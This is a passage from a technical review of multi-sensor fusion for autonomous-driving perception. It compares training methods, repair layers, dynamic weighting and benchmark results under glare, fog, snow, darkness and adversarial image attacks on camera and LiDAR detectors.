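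To benefit fully from sensor dropout, a network must be able to change how much weight it gives each sensor. In the linear model from Kim and Ghosh, suppose that the target depends only on evidence that both sensors record, with a total weight of 4. Without dropout, each sensor can have a weight of 2, and the prediction is half the correct value when one of them is blank. If half the training examples are complete, a quarter lack the first sensor and a quarter lack the second, the least-squares weights become 2.4 each. The prediction is then 20% too high when both sensors work and 40% too low when one is missing. The linear model has to use the same weights in both cases, but a deep network can in principle detect the blank input and rely more on the other sensor.

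Unlike a blank image, one affected by glare may still produce strong features. Tao and colleagues also point out that dropout deals with whole sensors. It can teach a network to manage without the camera, but not to use the clean part of a damaged frame.

Kim and Ghosh train on noisy inputs instead of missing ones. Both of their algorithms alternate between clean and noisy batches of training examples. For each noisy batch, the first algorithm makes one copy per sensor and adds noise to a different sensor's data in each copy. It then adjusts the network using only the copy with the largest loss. If camera noise produces a loss of 3 and LiDAR noise a loss of 1, the adjustment reduces the loss from camera noise. Over many batches, this tends to bring the two losses closer together.

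The second algorithm adds noise to the camera data in one faulty batch and to the LiDAR data in the next. Skipping the comparison saves computation, but it means training doesn't concentrate on the weaker sensor.

Kim and Ghosh tested both on AVOD, a car detector that averages camera and LiDAR features, using recordings from the KITTI driving dataset. The camera noise was very heavy, with a standard deviation of about 191 on the scale from 0 to 255. The table gives average precision for 3D detection of cars that KITTI rates as moderately difficult. The last column is the difference between the noisy-camera and noisy-LiDAR scores.

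| Training | Clean data | Worse of the two sensor faults | Difference between the faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data only | 72.7% | 41.8% | 22.4 points |
| Noise in both sensors at once | 66.7% | 52.7% | 12.7 points |
| Worst single-sensor fault | 67.1% | 62.1% | 3.4 points |
| Alternating single-sensor faults | 67.6% | 57.6% | 8.7 points |

Training on the worst fault raised the lower score by about 20 points and nearly removed the imbalance between the sensors. Training with noise in both sensors at once helped much less, as the linear theory suggests it could.

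Training on the worst fault lowered performance on clean data by about 5 points for moderate cars, and by less than half a point for easy and hard ones. Kim and Ghosh describe clean performance as preserved, which is fair for the easy and hard cars but not for the moderate ones.

In another test, a layer that learns which camera and LiDAR features to mix replaced the averaging step. Without any training on faults, this change raised the worst-fault score from 41.8% to 54.0%, but the clean score again fell, to 67.7%. The way a network combines features can therefore itself affect how vulnerable the network is to sensor failures.

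A second test used only 16 of the LiDAR's 64 laser lines and a quarter of the camera's rows. With the new mixing layer, training on the worst fault raised the lower score from 51.7% to 57.9%, while alternating faults raised it only to 53.3%. Alternating faults takes less computation, but it may therefore be enough for some faults and not for others. Neither noise nor missing rows reproduces glare, which can replace part of the scene with a clean white area.

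### Repairing features before fusion

Thai, Ly and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Before You Fuse*, leave a finished detector unchanged and insert small repair networks just before its fusion stage. If C stands for the camera features, the repaired features are

C′ = C + γR(C)

where R is a small network that calculates a correction and γ controls the correction's strength for each feature channel. Training starts with γ at zero, so the detector initially behaves exactly as before. Thai and colleagues then feed it artificially damaged inputs and train only the repair networks, using the detector's normal training loss. They don't require the repaired features to match those of a clean image. A repair counts as good if the fixed detector finds more objects with it.

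In the frame with glare, the white half may produce features unlike any in the training data, which the fusion stage may therefore treat as strong evidence. A correction could move these features towards values that have less effect on the classifier's output.

The LiDAR repair builds several alternative sets of features, compares each with the original at every position and adds a weighted mixture of the differences.

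The table shows results for two detectors with both repairs. The KITTI-C scores are average precision for cars and the nuScenes scores are mAP over several classes, so scores can only be compared within a row.

| Detector and dataset | Clean, before | Clean, after | Strong sun, before | Strong sun, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focals Conv-F, KITTI-C | 85.9% | 86.0% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| MoME, nuScenes | 71.2% | 70.7% | 60.2% | 66.8% |

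On nuScenes, strong sun showed the largest gain of the 21 corruptions. Scores improved on only 11 of them, and the average rose by one point. On KITTI-C, camera repair alone raised the average score on damaged data from 73.7% to 76.4%, LiDAR repair alone to 74.5%, and both together to 77.0%.

Most of the LiDAR repair's average gain came from having a trained correction, rather than from adjusting the mixture to the features at each position. Over 16 corruptions at one severity, constant mixing weights improved the score by 1.10 points and the best adaptive rule improved it by 1.27. The difference was larger in snow, where the gains were 3.0 and 4.8 points.

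When all the LiDAR data were missing, repair lowered the nuScenes score from 42.4% to 42.1%, as the data-processing inequality would suggest.

### When changing the weights helps

Weights that change from frame to frame are not automatically better than fixed ones. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Dynamic Fusion for Low-Quality Multimodal Data*, proved a condition under which they should help, for late fusion with two classes. The fused score is

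f(x) = Σ wₘ(x) fₘ(xₘ)

where fₘ is the classifier for sensor m and wₘ is its weight in frame x. Let ℓₘ be the loss of that sensor's own classifier, which is large when the classifier is confidently wrong. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected loss of the fused classifier is at most

Σ E(wₘ)Êₘ + Σ E(wₘ)Rₘ + Σ Cov(wₘ, ℓₘ) + M√(ln(1/δ)/2N)

E(wₘ) is the average weight, Êₘ is the classifier's average training loss, and Rₘ measures the classifier's flexibility. M is the number of sensors and N is the number of training examples.

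The covariance term is where fixed and changing weights differ. It is zero for fixed weights, and it is negative if a sensor tends to have a low weight in frames where its loss is high. The theorem therefore requires two things of every sensor:

E(wₘ, changing) = wₘ, fixed  and  correlation(wₘ, ℓₘ) ≤ 0

If both conditions hold and the two systems' classifiers are equally good and equally flexible, the upper bound on the loss is no higher with changing weights than with fixed ones.

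Suppose day and night frames are equally common, the camera's loss is 0.2 by day and 1.0 at night, and the thermal camera's loss is always 0.4. With fixed weights of 0.5, the weighted loss averages 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.50. If the camera's weight is 0.8 by day and 0.2 at night, with the rest going to the thermal camera, the average weights are still 0.5 but the weighted loss falls to 0.38. Reversing the camera's weights raises it to 0.62. The covariance between the camera's weight and its loss is −0.12 when the weight is higher by day and +0.12 when it is higher at night.

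The theorem compares upper bounds, so it doesn't guarantee fewer errors. It is also hard to apply, because a sensor's loss isn't known while driving and the designer has to find another quantity from which to estimate it.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues estimate it from the classifier's output. Their uncertainty measure, called the energy score, is

u = −T log Σ exp(sₖ/T)

where sₖ is the classifier's score for class k and T is a constant. A high score for any class gives a low u. The weight is w = αu + β with α negative, so a confident classifier gets a large weight. This works if confident classifiers are usually right.

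In the earlier daylight example, the camera contributed four times its reading to the sum. An average pedestrian, with a reading of 2, scored 8 for "pedestrian", and a saturated patch with a reading of −2 scored 8 for "bin". With the other class at 0, T = 1, α = −0.1 and β = 0, the weights come out as follows when the object is a pedestrian:

| Camera frame | Reading | Classifier's answer | Weight | Loss |
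|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 2 | Pedestrian, score 8 | 0.80 | 0.0003 |
| Borderline | 0.5 | Pedestrian, score 2 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Saturated | −2 | Bin, score 8 | 0.80 | 8.0 |

The saturated frame gets as much weight as the clear one, and far more than the borderline frame that the classifier got right. If the three kinds of frame are equally common, the correlation between weight and loss is about +0.49, which violates the theorem's condition. If saturated frames are rare, the correlation over all frames may still be negative. The theorem would then apply to the average, even though the saturated frames would still have harmful weights.

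Zhang, Wu and colleagues found that the energy score alone did not track the loss well enough. They recorded each example's average loss during training and added a penalty for giving a larger weight to an example with a higher loss. On noisy pictures of food with text, this raised the absolute correlation between weight and loss from 0.51 to 0.74. But the network can only learn this way about failures that resemble its training data.

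The paper's tests on indoor scenes with colour and depth images suggest that the training term also helps when the fusion weights are fixed. With heavy noise, plain late fusion was right 52.0% of the time and the full method 55.8%. The training term with fixed weights reached 55.4%, so changing the weights added 0.4 percentage points. The paper also reports only a mild correlation between weight and loss on these scenes.

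### Misleading reliability estimates

A reliability estimate can respond to damage and still give the wrong sensor more influence. When Tao and colleagues damaged both the LiDAR and the camera, the LiDAR's influence fell sharply, but the camera's kept growing even as its images got worse. This is probably because the LiDAR's variance rises more steeply. Total loss of signal raised it to 58 times its clean value, compared with 38 times for the camera. The sensor-level factor compares the two variances, so a damaged camera can appear reliable when the LiDAR is also damaged.

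This is a calibration problem, because equal damage to different sensors should produce comparable estimates. In the same tests, low light raised the camera's variance about sevenfold but reduced its share by only 0.01, so at night nearly all the discounting would have to come from the cell-level factor. Local overexposure raised the variance about 23-fold and reduced the share by 0.09. A shift in colour barely changed the variance, which may mean that the network is insensitive to such shifts or that it fails to detect a harmful one.

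Direct checks for saturation or darkness can help because they don't depend on how confident the classifier is. Tao and colleagues recommend a separate sensor-health signal or a fallback policy for total signal loss, when their variance maps no longer show which cells are usable. A deliberate attack is harder to handle because an attacker who knows how the system estimates reliability can look for a change that causes an error without lowering the estimate.

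### Alignment and running time

Fusion by position assumes that a pedestrian appears in the same place in both images. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Fusion on Low-quality Data*, treat poor alignment as a separate kind of noise, because a pair of images can be misleading even when each is clear. Mazhar and colleagues matched points in the colour and thermal images by hand and used one transformation for the whole picture, which can't be right at every distance. If two cameras sit 10 centimetres apart and have a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object 50 metres away shifts by 2 pixels between the images and one 5 metres away shifts by 20. An alignment that is correct at 50 metres is therefore 18 pixels off at 5 metres.

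Jahan and colleagues instead search for the transformation that makes each pair of images most similar. This can correct for changes between frames, but unlike a transformation measured in advance, it could fail just when the thermal image matters most, because a dark or saturated colour image may contain too little detail to match.

The extra computation varies widely. Kim and Ghosh's algorithms add work only during training. Thai and colleagues' two repairs increased the time per frame from 43.5 to 47.0 milliseconds on one detector and from 254.5 to 260.3 on another. GEM took about 106 milliseconds per frame on a laptop-class processor with a separate graphics card. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 1.5 metres in that time. A lighter feature extractor halved the time, but it lowered mAP on the street scenes from 76.9% to 66.3% in the version of GEM that joins the weighted features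 instead of averaging them.

Jahan and colleagues report that their reliability-weighted method takes 3.1 milliseconds per image. That figure probably excludes the time spent aligning the images. A simpler fusion method in the same paper also aligns them, with up to 100 rounds of optimisation, yet its reported time of 2.07 milliseconds is no longer than the detector takes on thermal images alone.

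## Tests of fusion on degraded recordings

A fusion network with a sensible way to discount a failing camera may still do worse on a dark road than a thermal camera alone. Researchers test for this by recording scenes in real darkness, glare or fog, or by degrading clean recordings in software.

### A 200,000-lux lamp

Zhang and colleagues drove a car towards a 6,000-watt xenon lamp strong enough to blind a camera. The lamp peaked at 200,000 lux, roughly twice the light of direct midday sun. A mannequin and two other cars stood in view. They ran the object detector YOLOv3 on ten seconds of footage from an ordinary camera and a thermal one. The table shows the detector's recall for each object.

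| Images given to YOLOv3 | Mannequin | Car in front | Car at the back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary camera | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Thermal camera | 44.3% | 0% | 60.0% |
| Thermal, contrast enhanced | 58.6% | 30.0% | 62.9% |
| Thermal, processed by a model of the retina | 67.1% | 45.0% | 78.6% |

In the ordinary images, YOLOv3 detected only the halo around the lamp, which it labelled "dog". In the thermal images, it detected the mannequin almost half the time. Processing the thermal images raised recall for every object, probably because they already contained useful detail that the detector had missed.

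Recall does not measure false alarms, so the processed images may also have produced more of them. The sample is also small. The percentages for the mannequin and the rear car are all consistent with a total of 70 frames, and frames from a single approach look very similar.

Zhang and colleagues did not fuse the two cameras. The ordinary camera could not have improved recall, and plain averaging might have lowered it by pulling the thermal detector's scores below the threshold.

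LiDAR would not have helped much either. At 40 metres, it returned four points from the mannequin and ten from a black car, too few to classify either. The same survey rates strong light as only a slight problem for LiDAR, but that rating evidently doesn't cover light this strong.

### Pedestrians at night

Night recordings cover far more scenes, but their lighting is uncontrolled. KAIST, a widely used collection, has 95,328 pairs of colour and thermal images taken from the roof of a car. According to *Illumination-aware Faster R-CNN for Robust Multispectral Pedestrian Detection* (2018), a beam splitter gives both cameras the same view, and the test set has 1,455 daytime images and 797 night images. The usual score is the miss rate, the share of pedestrians that a detector fails to find, averaged over settings that allow between one false alarm per hundred images and one per image.

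*Multimodal Object Detection via Probabilistic Ensembling* (2021) compared single-sensor and fused detectors on the KAIST dataset. With colour images alone, the miss rate was 14.6% by day and 27.4% at night. A thermal detector did notably better than the colour one at night, even though the thermal images have only about a quarter as many pixels, but notably worse by day. Mid-level fusion struck a balance between the two and scored better overall than either.

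A fused detector can have the best overall score without beating the better single sensor either by day or at night. Suppose half the images are from the night. The colour detector misses 10% of pedestrians by day and 30% at night, the thermal detector misses 30% by day and 10% at night, and the fused detector misses 15% in both. Overall, fusion misses 15% and each single sensor misses 20%, but a car that used colour by day and thermal at night would miss only 10%. A night-time score for fusion should therefore be reported with a thermal score from the same night.

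The 2021 paper also found that a very simple form of late fusion did well by day and at night. Where the two detectors' boxes overlap, this method keeps the one with the higher confidence score. This would be risky in glare, since a saturated patch can produce a wrong detection with a high score.

Fused detectors improved quickly on KAIST. The best of four designs in *Multispectral Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2016) had a miss rate of 37.0%. The detector in *Weakly Aligned Cross-Modal Learning for Multispectral Pedestrian Detection* (2019) reached 9.9% by day and 8.4% at night. Some of the improvement may come from better labels, since researchers had corrected the noisy originals. The 2019 detector's slightly lower miss rate at night suggests that it relied heavily on the thermal images after dark.

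Alignment also matters at night. The grey and thermal images in CVC-14, another pedestrian collection, do not line up well. The 2019 detector, designed for poorly aligned pairs, had a night-time miss rate of 18.1% on them, compared with 30.8% for the best earlier method. Both methods used the same two sensors, so the improvement came from how the 2019 detector processed their images.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use both collections. *Strip-Fusion* (2026) reports separate day and night miss rates on each. Its main test counts only pedestrians who are taller than 55 pixels and either fully visible or partly hidden. A low miss rate is therefore weak evidence that a detector finds distant pedestrians, whom a fast car needs to detect early.

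*LLVIP* (2021) introduced 15,488 closely aligned pairs of visible and infrared images, most of them very dark. According to *Application of image-to-image translation in improving pedestrian detection* (2022), the dataset's makers marked pedestrians in the infrared images, where people stood out clearly, and copied the boxes to the visible ones. This let them label people they could not see in the visible images, but it favours the infrared camera. They might have missed a pedestrian who was as warm as the wall behind, and a detector that found that person in the visible image would then be scored as raising a false alarm.

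*LLVIP* reports that fusing the images combines complementary information, but that existing algorithms performed poorly in very low light. More detail in a fused image doesn't necessarily lead to more correct detections. In the drone tests by Jahan and colleagues, a detector using thermal images alone scored slightly higher than one using fused images.

### Real fog

*Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (2019) introduced bad-weather recordings from an ordinary camera, a LiDAR, a radar, a gated near-infrared camera and a thermal camera. Its network weights each sensor by the entropy of its readings, a measure of how varied they are. A saturated white patch has no variation, so this method could discount it even if a classifier would be confident about it. A brightened night picture is harder to judge because its noise also adds variation.

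In hard conditions, including dense fog and snow, the network's average precision was more than 8 percentage points higher than that of other fusion methods. It also handled distortions that were absent from its training data and affected some sensors more than others. But this lead over other fusion methods doesn't establish that the network outperforms the best single sensor. In dense fog that sensor might be the gated camera, which Zhang and colleagues rate well above LiDAR and ordinary cameras.

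### How to measure a fusion gain

Researchers often report how much of its clean score a fused detector keeps when a sensor fails. To find out whether fusion helped, they also need a single-sensor score under the same fault:

share kept = fused score with the fault / fused score on clean data

fusion gain = fused score with the fault − best single-sensor score with the fault

Suppose LiDAR alone scores 58 in camera glare. A fused detector that drops from 60 on clean recordings to 54 in glare keeps 90% of its clean score, but its fusion gain (its score minus that of LiDAR alone) is −4. Another that drops from 75 to 63 keeps only 84%, but its fusion gain is +5. A detector that never uses its camera would keep 100% of its clean score and have a fusion gain of zero.

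*MultiCorrupt* (2024) introduced a benchmark of the same name that applies ten kinds of corruption to recordings from a LiDAR and several cameras. The paper tested five detectors that fuse these sensors and found that their robustness depended on both the kind of corruption and the fusion method.

In *SB-BEVFUSION*, Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026) tested their detector on the nuScenes validation set with five of the ten corruptions, each at three severities. The five were fog, motion blur, missing LiDAR beams, and misalignment between the sensors in space or in time, so the tests did not cover darkness or glare. The detector averages the camera and LiDAR features if both are present and uses the remaining set if one is missing. They trained its later layers on a shuffled mixture of camera-only, LiDAR-only and combined data.

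The table gives NDS, the combined nuScenes score, on a scale from 0 to 100. The averages and shares are calculated from the scores Essl and colleagues list for each corruption.

| Detector | Both sensors, clean | LiDAR only, clean | Camera only, clean | Both, average with corruptions | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 70.3 | 53.6 | 10.7 | 52.7 | 74.9% |
| UniBEV | 68.5 | 65.3 | 42.4 | 52.5 | 76.6% |
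| SB-BEVFusion | 69.7 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 53.2 | 76.3% |

BEVFusion's score falls by 16.7 points without its camera, but BEVFusion had never learned to work without one, so its own LiDAR-only score is a poor baseline for measuring what the camera adds. SB-BEVFusion starts from the same detector, retrains only the layers after the sensors' own networks, and scores 69.6 with LiDAR alone. With both sensors, BEVFusion scores 0.7 points above that figure and SB-BEVFusion scores 0.1 points above it.

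The gain from fusion also depends on the metric. SB-BEVFusion scored 67.4 mAP with camera and LiDAR and 64.5 with LiDAR alone, a gain of 2.9 points, but mAP does not measure how accurately a model estimates speed or size.

Essl and colleagues report that SB-BEVFusion kept 76.8% of its clean score, the highest share in their comparison. The scores they list give 76.3%, slightly below UniBEV, so the reported figure may be a misprint. The difference between the two detectors is tiny either way. Another version of SB-BEVFusion, which keeps the larger of each pair of feature values, had the highest average score under corruption, at 53.8. Its reported share was lower, at 75.9%, because its clean score was higher.

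Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, tested models outside computer vision that estimate quantities such as tyre temperature or heart rate from several sensors. The model with the best overall accuracy on clean data had the largest relative loss of accuracy when a sensor failed. They therefore report the average error, the relative loss, and the lowest severity at which some fault makes a model no better than always guessing the average. For a fused detector, the equivalent would be the mildest fault at which it does no better than its best single sensor.

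### Simulated sunlight, noise and blur

nuScenes-C also applies software damage to the nuScenes validation recordings. Its faults include bad weather, noise in either sensor, motion blur and damage to the LiDAR points on individual objects. Narayanan, Sai and colleagues (2026), in *MambaFusion*, report the highest average in their comparison of fused detectors, 68.5 mAP over all the faults against 74.9 on clean data. Their network estimates the reliability of each sensor at each position and trained with one sensor sometimes missing.

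The single-sensor scores in this table come from CenterPoint, a LiDAR detector, and BEVFormer, a camera detector. If a fault affects only one sensor, the table lists the other sensor's score on clean data.

| Condition | LiDAR only | Camera only | MambaFusion | Gain over the better sensor | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 59.3 | 41.7 | 74.9 | 15.6 | – |
| Strong sunlight | 54.2 | 41.7 | 68.0 | 13.8 | 90.8% |
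| Gaussian noise in the camera | 59.3 | 15.0 | 74.6 | 15.3 | 99.6% |
| Motion blur | 59.3 | 19.8 | 73.8 | 14.5 | 98.5% |
| Fog | 43.8 | 32.8 | 66.5 | 22.7 | 88.8% |
| Snow | 55.9 | 5.7 | 65.2 | 9.3 | 87.0% |
| Average over 21 faults | 51.6 | 34.2 | 68.5 | 16.9 | 91.5% |

Narayanan and colleagues report a lower average for the LiDAR detector, 49.8, because they leave out the four faults that affect only the camera. A fair comparison has to include them, since camera noise would not affect a LiDAR-only car.

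Part of each gain comes from a better network rather than the second sensor. With its camera switched off, MambaFusion scored about 63.8 mAP, which is 85.2% of its clean score and 4.5 points above CenterPoint. The camera therefore accounts for about 11 points of MambaFusion's 15.6-point lead over CenterPoint on clean data.

In this benchmark, "strong sunlight" mostly tests the effect of degraded LiDAR data, so the result is less relevant to glare than the name suggests. The camera detector scored 41.7 both on clean data and in simulated sunlight, while the LiDAR detector lost 5 points. Another camera detector, DETR3D, also kept nearly all of its score. The xenon lamp, by contrast, left the ordinary camera with no correct detections. Thai and colleagues' large improvement in strong sun on nuScenes is also weaker evidence about glare if they simulated sunlight in the same way.

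Under simulated sunlight, TransFusion, an older fused detector, kept 83% of its performance on clean data but scored only 55.1, less than a point above LiDAR alone. MambaFusion, another fused detector, stayed well ahead of both single-sensor detectors.

The listed faults do not include darkness. The closest are camera noise and motion blur, because a dark scene produces noise and a longer exposure adds blur. MambaFusion scored very high on both. Noise cut the camera detector's score by almost two-thirds, but MambaFusion's fell by only 0.3 points. MambaFusion lost about 11 points when its camera was switched off completely.

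The noisy images must therefore still have been useful to MambaFusion, unless the tests differed. A camera detector can fail on unfamiliar noise even when the image still contains most of the information. MambaFusion also uses eight frames at a time, which could help it average out noise that differs between frames. However, Narayanan and colleagues took the other detectors' scores from an earlier paper, so the comparison would be distorted if the two groups generated the noise differently. Testing all the detectors independently on the same damaged files would settle this.

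### When one sensor would do better than two

Even in recent tests, fused detectors can score lower than one of their sensors would alone. MambaFusion's mAP fell to 46.0 when a simulated fault cut away part of the LiDAR's field of view. With the LiDAR switched off, its mAP was about 50.4, or 67.3% of its clean score, so it would have done better without the damaged LiDAR's data. This suggests that much of the loss was avoidable, although Narayanan and colleagues call the low score an intrinsic limitation.

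UniBEV also showed catastrophic fusion in the tests by Essl and colleagues. At the most severe loss of LiDAR beams, it scored 39.8 in NDS, compared with 42.4 when it had only its camera.

Camera failures had larger effects in Hao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters for Robust Multi-Sensor HD Map Construction?*. Their task is to draw a map of lane dividers, road edges and pedestrian crossings from what the car's sensors record. They built 13 kinds of sensor damage from nuScenes recordings, with three severities each:

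- Two affect only the cameras: a camera crash and lost frames.
- Two affect only the LiDAR: interference between units (crosstalk) and a mismatch between LiDAR sensors.
- Four combine a camera fault with a LiDAR fault.
- Five affect both sensors through fog, snow, motion blur, or misalignment in space or time.

They report the share of the clean score that each system kept, averaged over the severities. Multiplying that share by the clean mAP gives the score during a camera crash:

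| System | LiDAR only, clean | Both, clean | Both, camera crash | Gain over LiDAR only | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapTR | 55.6 | 62.5 | 49.2 | −6.4 | 78.7% |
| HIMap | 64.3 | 74.3 | 47.1 | −17.2 | 63.4% |
| RoboMap, built on HIMap | 64.3 | 77.0 | 71.7 | +7.4 | 93.2% |

The LiDAR is undamaged in this test, so the right comparison is the clean score for LiDAR alone. HIMap has the better clean score of the two original systems, but it did worse than MapTR after the crash. MapTR kept 78.7% of its score, but it would have done better without any cameras.

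RoboMap is Hao and colleagues' improved version of HIMap. It adds a fusion layer that lets each sensor's features draw on the other's, hides parts of the training data, and uses sensor dropout. Sensor dropout by itself fixed most of HIMap's problem, giving a score of about 65 after a camera crash, roughly the same as for LiDAR alone.

RoboMap's gain of 7.4 points is hard to interpret. Hao and colleagues describe the crash as a complete loss of the cameras, but they test it at three severities, so some cameras may have kept working at the milder ones. If all of them failed, the gain came from better training rather than from a second sensor.

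### Fog and snow

Training with dropped sensors helped much less when fog or snow degraded both sensors. In fog, the original HIMap kept 75.6% of its clean score, but only 70.9% with this training alone. With all three of RoboMap's changes, it kept 76.7%. The fog scores were about 56 for the original HIMap and 59 for RoboMap. In snow, HIMap kept 23.8% and RoboMap 30.4%, for scores of about 18 and 23.

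A fusion layer can shift its weight to the LiDAR if the camera crashes. If heavy snow degrades the data from both sensors, the lane markings may be missing from both sets of features. Hao and colleagues do not give single-sensor scores for fog or snow, so the fusion gain in those conditions is unknown. But RoboMap improved on HIMap by about 25 points in a camera crash and by only 3 to 6 points in fog and snow.

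In the tests by Essl and colleagues, SB-BEVFusion had an NDS of 64.6 in light fog, 60.0 in medium fog and 35.7 in the heaviest. Its average of 53.4 obscures the sharp drop in the heaviest fog. All six detectors in the comparison scored between 34.5 and 37.4 there, so the choice of fusion method made little difference. They might have done better with LiDAR alone if the fog was only in the camera images, as the label "camera fog" suggests. If it affected the LiDAR too, the clean LiDAR score doesn't show how well LiDAR alone would have done.

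Fusion can still improve detection when the same condition degrades both sensors. On nuScenes-C, fog lowered the LiDAR detector's mAP by 15.5 points and the camera detector's by 8.9. The fused detector, BEVFusion, fell from 68.5 to 54.1, but its lead over LiDAR alone was 10.3 points, slightly more than the 9.2 on clean data. Each sensor evidently still detected some objects that the other missed.

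FUTR3D, another fused detector, led the LiDAR detector by 4.9 points on clean data but fell behind it in the nuScenes-C snow test, scoring 52.7 to the LiDAR detector's 55.9. FUTR3D still kept 82% of its clean score, so that percentage alone would not have shown that it had lost its lead.

MambaFusion's lead over LiDAR alone also shrank in snow, from 15.6 points to 9.3. Narayanan and colleagues attribute this to damage in both sensors. In their table, however, the LiDAR detector lost only 3.4 points in snow while the camera detector lost 36, which suggests that the camera was the main cause. MambaFusion scored 65.2 in snow, close to the 63.8 it reached with clean LiDAR and no camera. RoboFusion scored 67.1 in the same snow, so a higher score was possible with that LiDAR data.

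The snow tests in the two benchmarks clearly differ. Snow lowered MambaFusion's score by 13% relative to its clean score, and HIMap's by 76%. The tasks are different, and painted lane markings may be harder to recover from LiDAR than whole cars, but the simulated snow may also have been much heavier in HIMap's benchmark. A claim that a fused system is "robust to snow" should therefore name the benchmark and the severity.

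### Why damaged files differ from bad light

Software can apply the same fault at several strengths to the same scene, so any change in the score comes from the fault. Real night recordings differ from day recordings in traffic, temperature and clothing as well as light, so darkness may not account for all of the difference between the day and night scores on KAIST.

Pictures darkened by software have too little noise because the originals were taken in good light. In the earlier example of a coat against a wall, the daylight picture had noise of about 100. Dividing everything by 400 gives the right brightness for a dark street, but it also cuts the noise to 0.25, when the true noise at that light level is about 5. With so little noise, the coat is easy to separate from the wall. To simulate darkness properly, the software has to add the missing photon noise and the camera's read noise.

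Simulated glare has the same problem, because software that adds a uniform veil of light to a picture leaves out the veil's photon noise, which more than tripled the noise in the earlier glare example.

Saturation is harder to simulate from a finished picture. Software can brighten the picture and cut off values above 255, which erases the differences between bright surfaces just as a sensor would. But it cannot restore detail in a sky that was already white. If it darkens the picture, that sky turns a flat grey, whereas a camera with a shorter exposure might have recorded clouds.

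Brandt and colleagues show that a benchmark can include clipping as a fault of its own. They scale each sensor's readings to a standard deviation of 1 and limit them to the range from −h to h, where

h = 3 × (1 − severity)

At a severity of 0.8, the clipping limit h is 0.6, so readings of 1 and 2.5 both become 0.6. In a milder version, readings beyond the limit still rise, but more slowly. On average across models and datasets, this milder clipping raised the error by 7%, while a sensor stuck at a constant value raised it by 92%. A saturated white patch in an image may be more like the stuck sensor, since its pixels have the same value whatever that part of the scene contains.

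Brandt and colleagues also tested an ideal case in which the system is told which sensor has failed and replaces that sensor's readings with their average from the training data. In this case, a model trained with missing sensors had only 3.4% more error than on clean data. Software can often detect saturation, so this approach might also work for glare. However, they damaged only one sensor at a time, and none of their data came from images.

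The xenon lamp test used real sensors, so its photon noise and clipping were genuine, and the experimenters could control the lamp. Repeating the scene with the lamp off and at several brightness levels, and comparing a fused detector with the single-sensor ones, would show how bright the glare must be before fusion does worse than the thermal camera alone.

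## Attacks on one sensor's data in a fusion system

The faults in the benchmarks on degraded recordings came from simulated weather and broken equipment and were not tuned to cause errors. An attacker who tunes a change to the camera image may still leave the LiDAR or radar untouched, and data from that sensor could be enough to keep the decision correct. In the pedestrian example, adding a thermal camera raised the shift an attacker needed in the dark camera's reading from 0.5 to 3.6. This shift is much harder to calculate for real detectors, so researchers attack them and measure the result.

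As with degraded recordings, an evaluation needs to compare the fused system's score with that of the unattacked sensor alone. Testing a camera-only detector under the same attack also shows whether adding the second sensor helps. Several published studies lack one or both of these baselines.

### Four versions of one detector

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, ran an early controlled comparison of four versions of YOLOv4, a detector that draws 2D boxes on an image. Two used a single sensor, and two combined a camera with a LiDAR. To make the sensors comparable, they turned each LiDAR scan into an image in which each pixel held an estimated depth and the distance to the laser point that the estimate came from.

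The early-fusion version stacks these two values on the three colour values and runs one network on all five. The other fused version has a separate feature network for each sensor and joins the features before the layers that predict boxes. Wang and colleagues call this late fusion, but it is mid-level fusion as defined earlier.

They trained all four versions from scratch because pretraining on photographs might bias a network towards the camera. The training recordings came from Waymo, a company that runs driverless taxis. The test set had 202 frames, one from each validation sequence.

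| Detector | mAP with no attack |
|---|---|
| Camera and LiDAR, early fusion | 0.361 |
| Camera and LiDAR, mid-level fusion | 0.350 |
| Camera only | 0.322 |
| LiDAR only | 0.238 |

In the main tests, the attacker knew the whole network and used its gradients to find a harmful change. The attacker could shift every colour value by a few steps on the brightness scale or move every laser point by a fraction of a metre, but not both in the same test. A second version of each attack allowed changes only inside the boxes around cars, which is closer to what someone could do with a sticker.

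Under all of these attacks, the fused detectors did better than the detector that had only the attacked sensor. When the attack covered the whole image, early fusion was much more robust than the camera-only version and clearly better than mid-level fusion. Early and mid-level fusion were nearly equal under the other attacks.

A stricter test compares the fused detector with the LiDAR-only detector, which stays at 0.238 when the image is attacked. A fused detector that scores below this under attack would do better without its camera. Wang and colleagues describe all their models as very bad under the strongest whole-image attacks, which suggests that the fused ones scored below 0.238.

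### A detector that follows the LiDAR and still falls to the camera

In *Sensor Adversarial Traits*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2021) attacked AVOD, the camera and LiDAR detector that Kim and Ghosh had trained on noisy data. They had full knowledge of the network and changed only the image. To hide an object, their method lowers the confidence of the highest-scoring box around it until that box disappears, then does the same to the box that replaces it. A penalty on the size of the change keeps the image looking normal.

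In 3,000 samples from KITTI, the attack hid 94% of 10,920 vehicles and 97% of 7,585 pedestrians and cyclists. A variant that created false objects worked 89% of the time for vehicles, even though the experimenters had excluded every candidate box that contained no laser points. A single visible patch designed to work on any vehicle hid 64% of them, while a patch of random noise in the same place hid none.

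AVOD relied mainly on its LiDAR. Park and colleagues showed this by pairing each of 600 images with each of 600 LiDAR scans, so that nearly every pair combined two different streets. AVOD still placed 91% of the boxes correctly, judged by the LiDAR scene. However, changing only the image could make it miss almost any object.

These two results are compatible. Suppose a detector gives the LiDAR's evidence a weight of 9 and the camera's a weight of 1, and a real car produces evidence of +1 in each. The sum is 10. An ordinary picture of the wrong street might give camera evidence of −1, and the sum of 8 still indicates a car. An optimised picture might give −10, far outside the range of ordinary pictures, and the sum falls to −1. Similarly, the bound that Yang, Wei and colleagues proved implies that a sensor with a low weight is still a good target if the network reacts sharply to small changes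 in its data. Swapping in natural images measures how much a detector depends on its camera, but can badly understate what an attacker could do through that camera.

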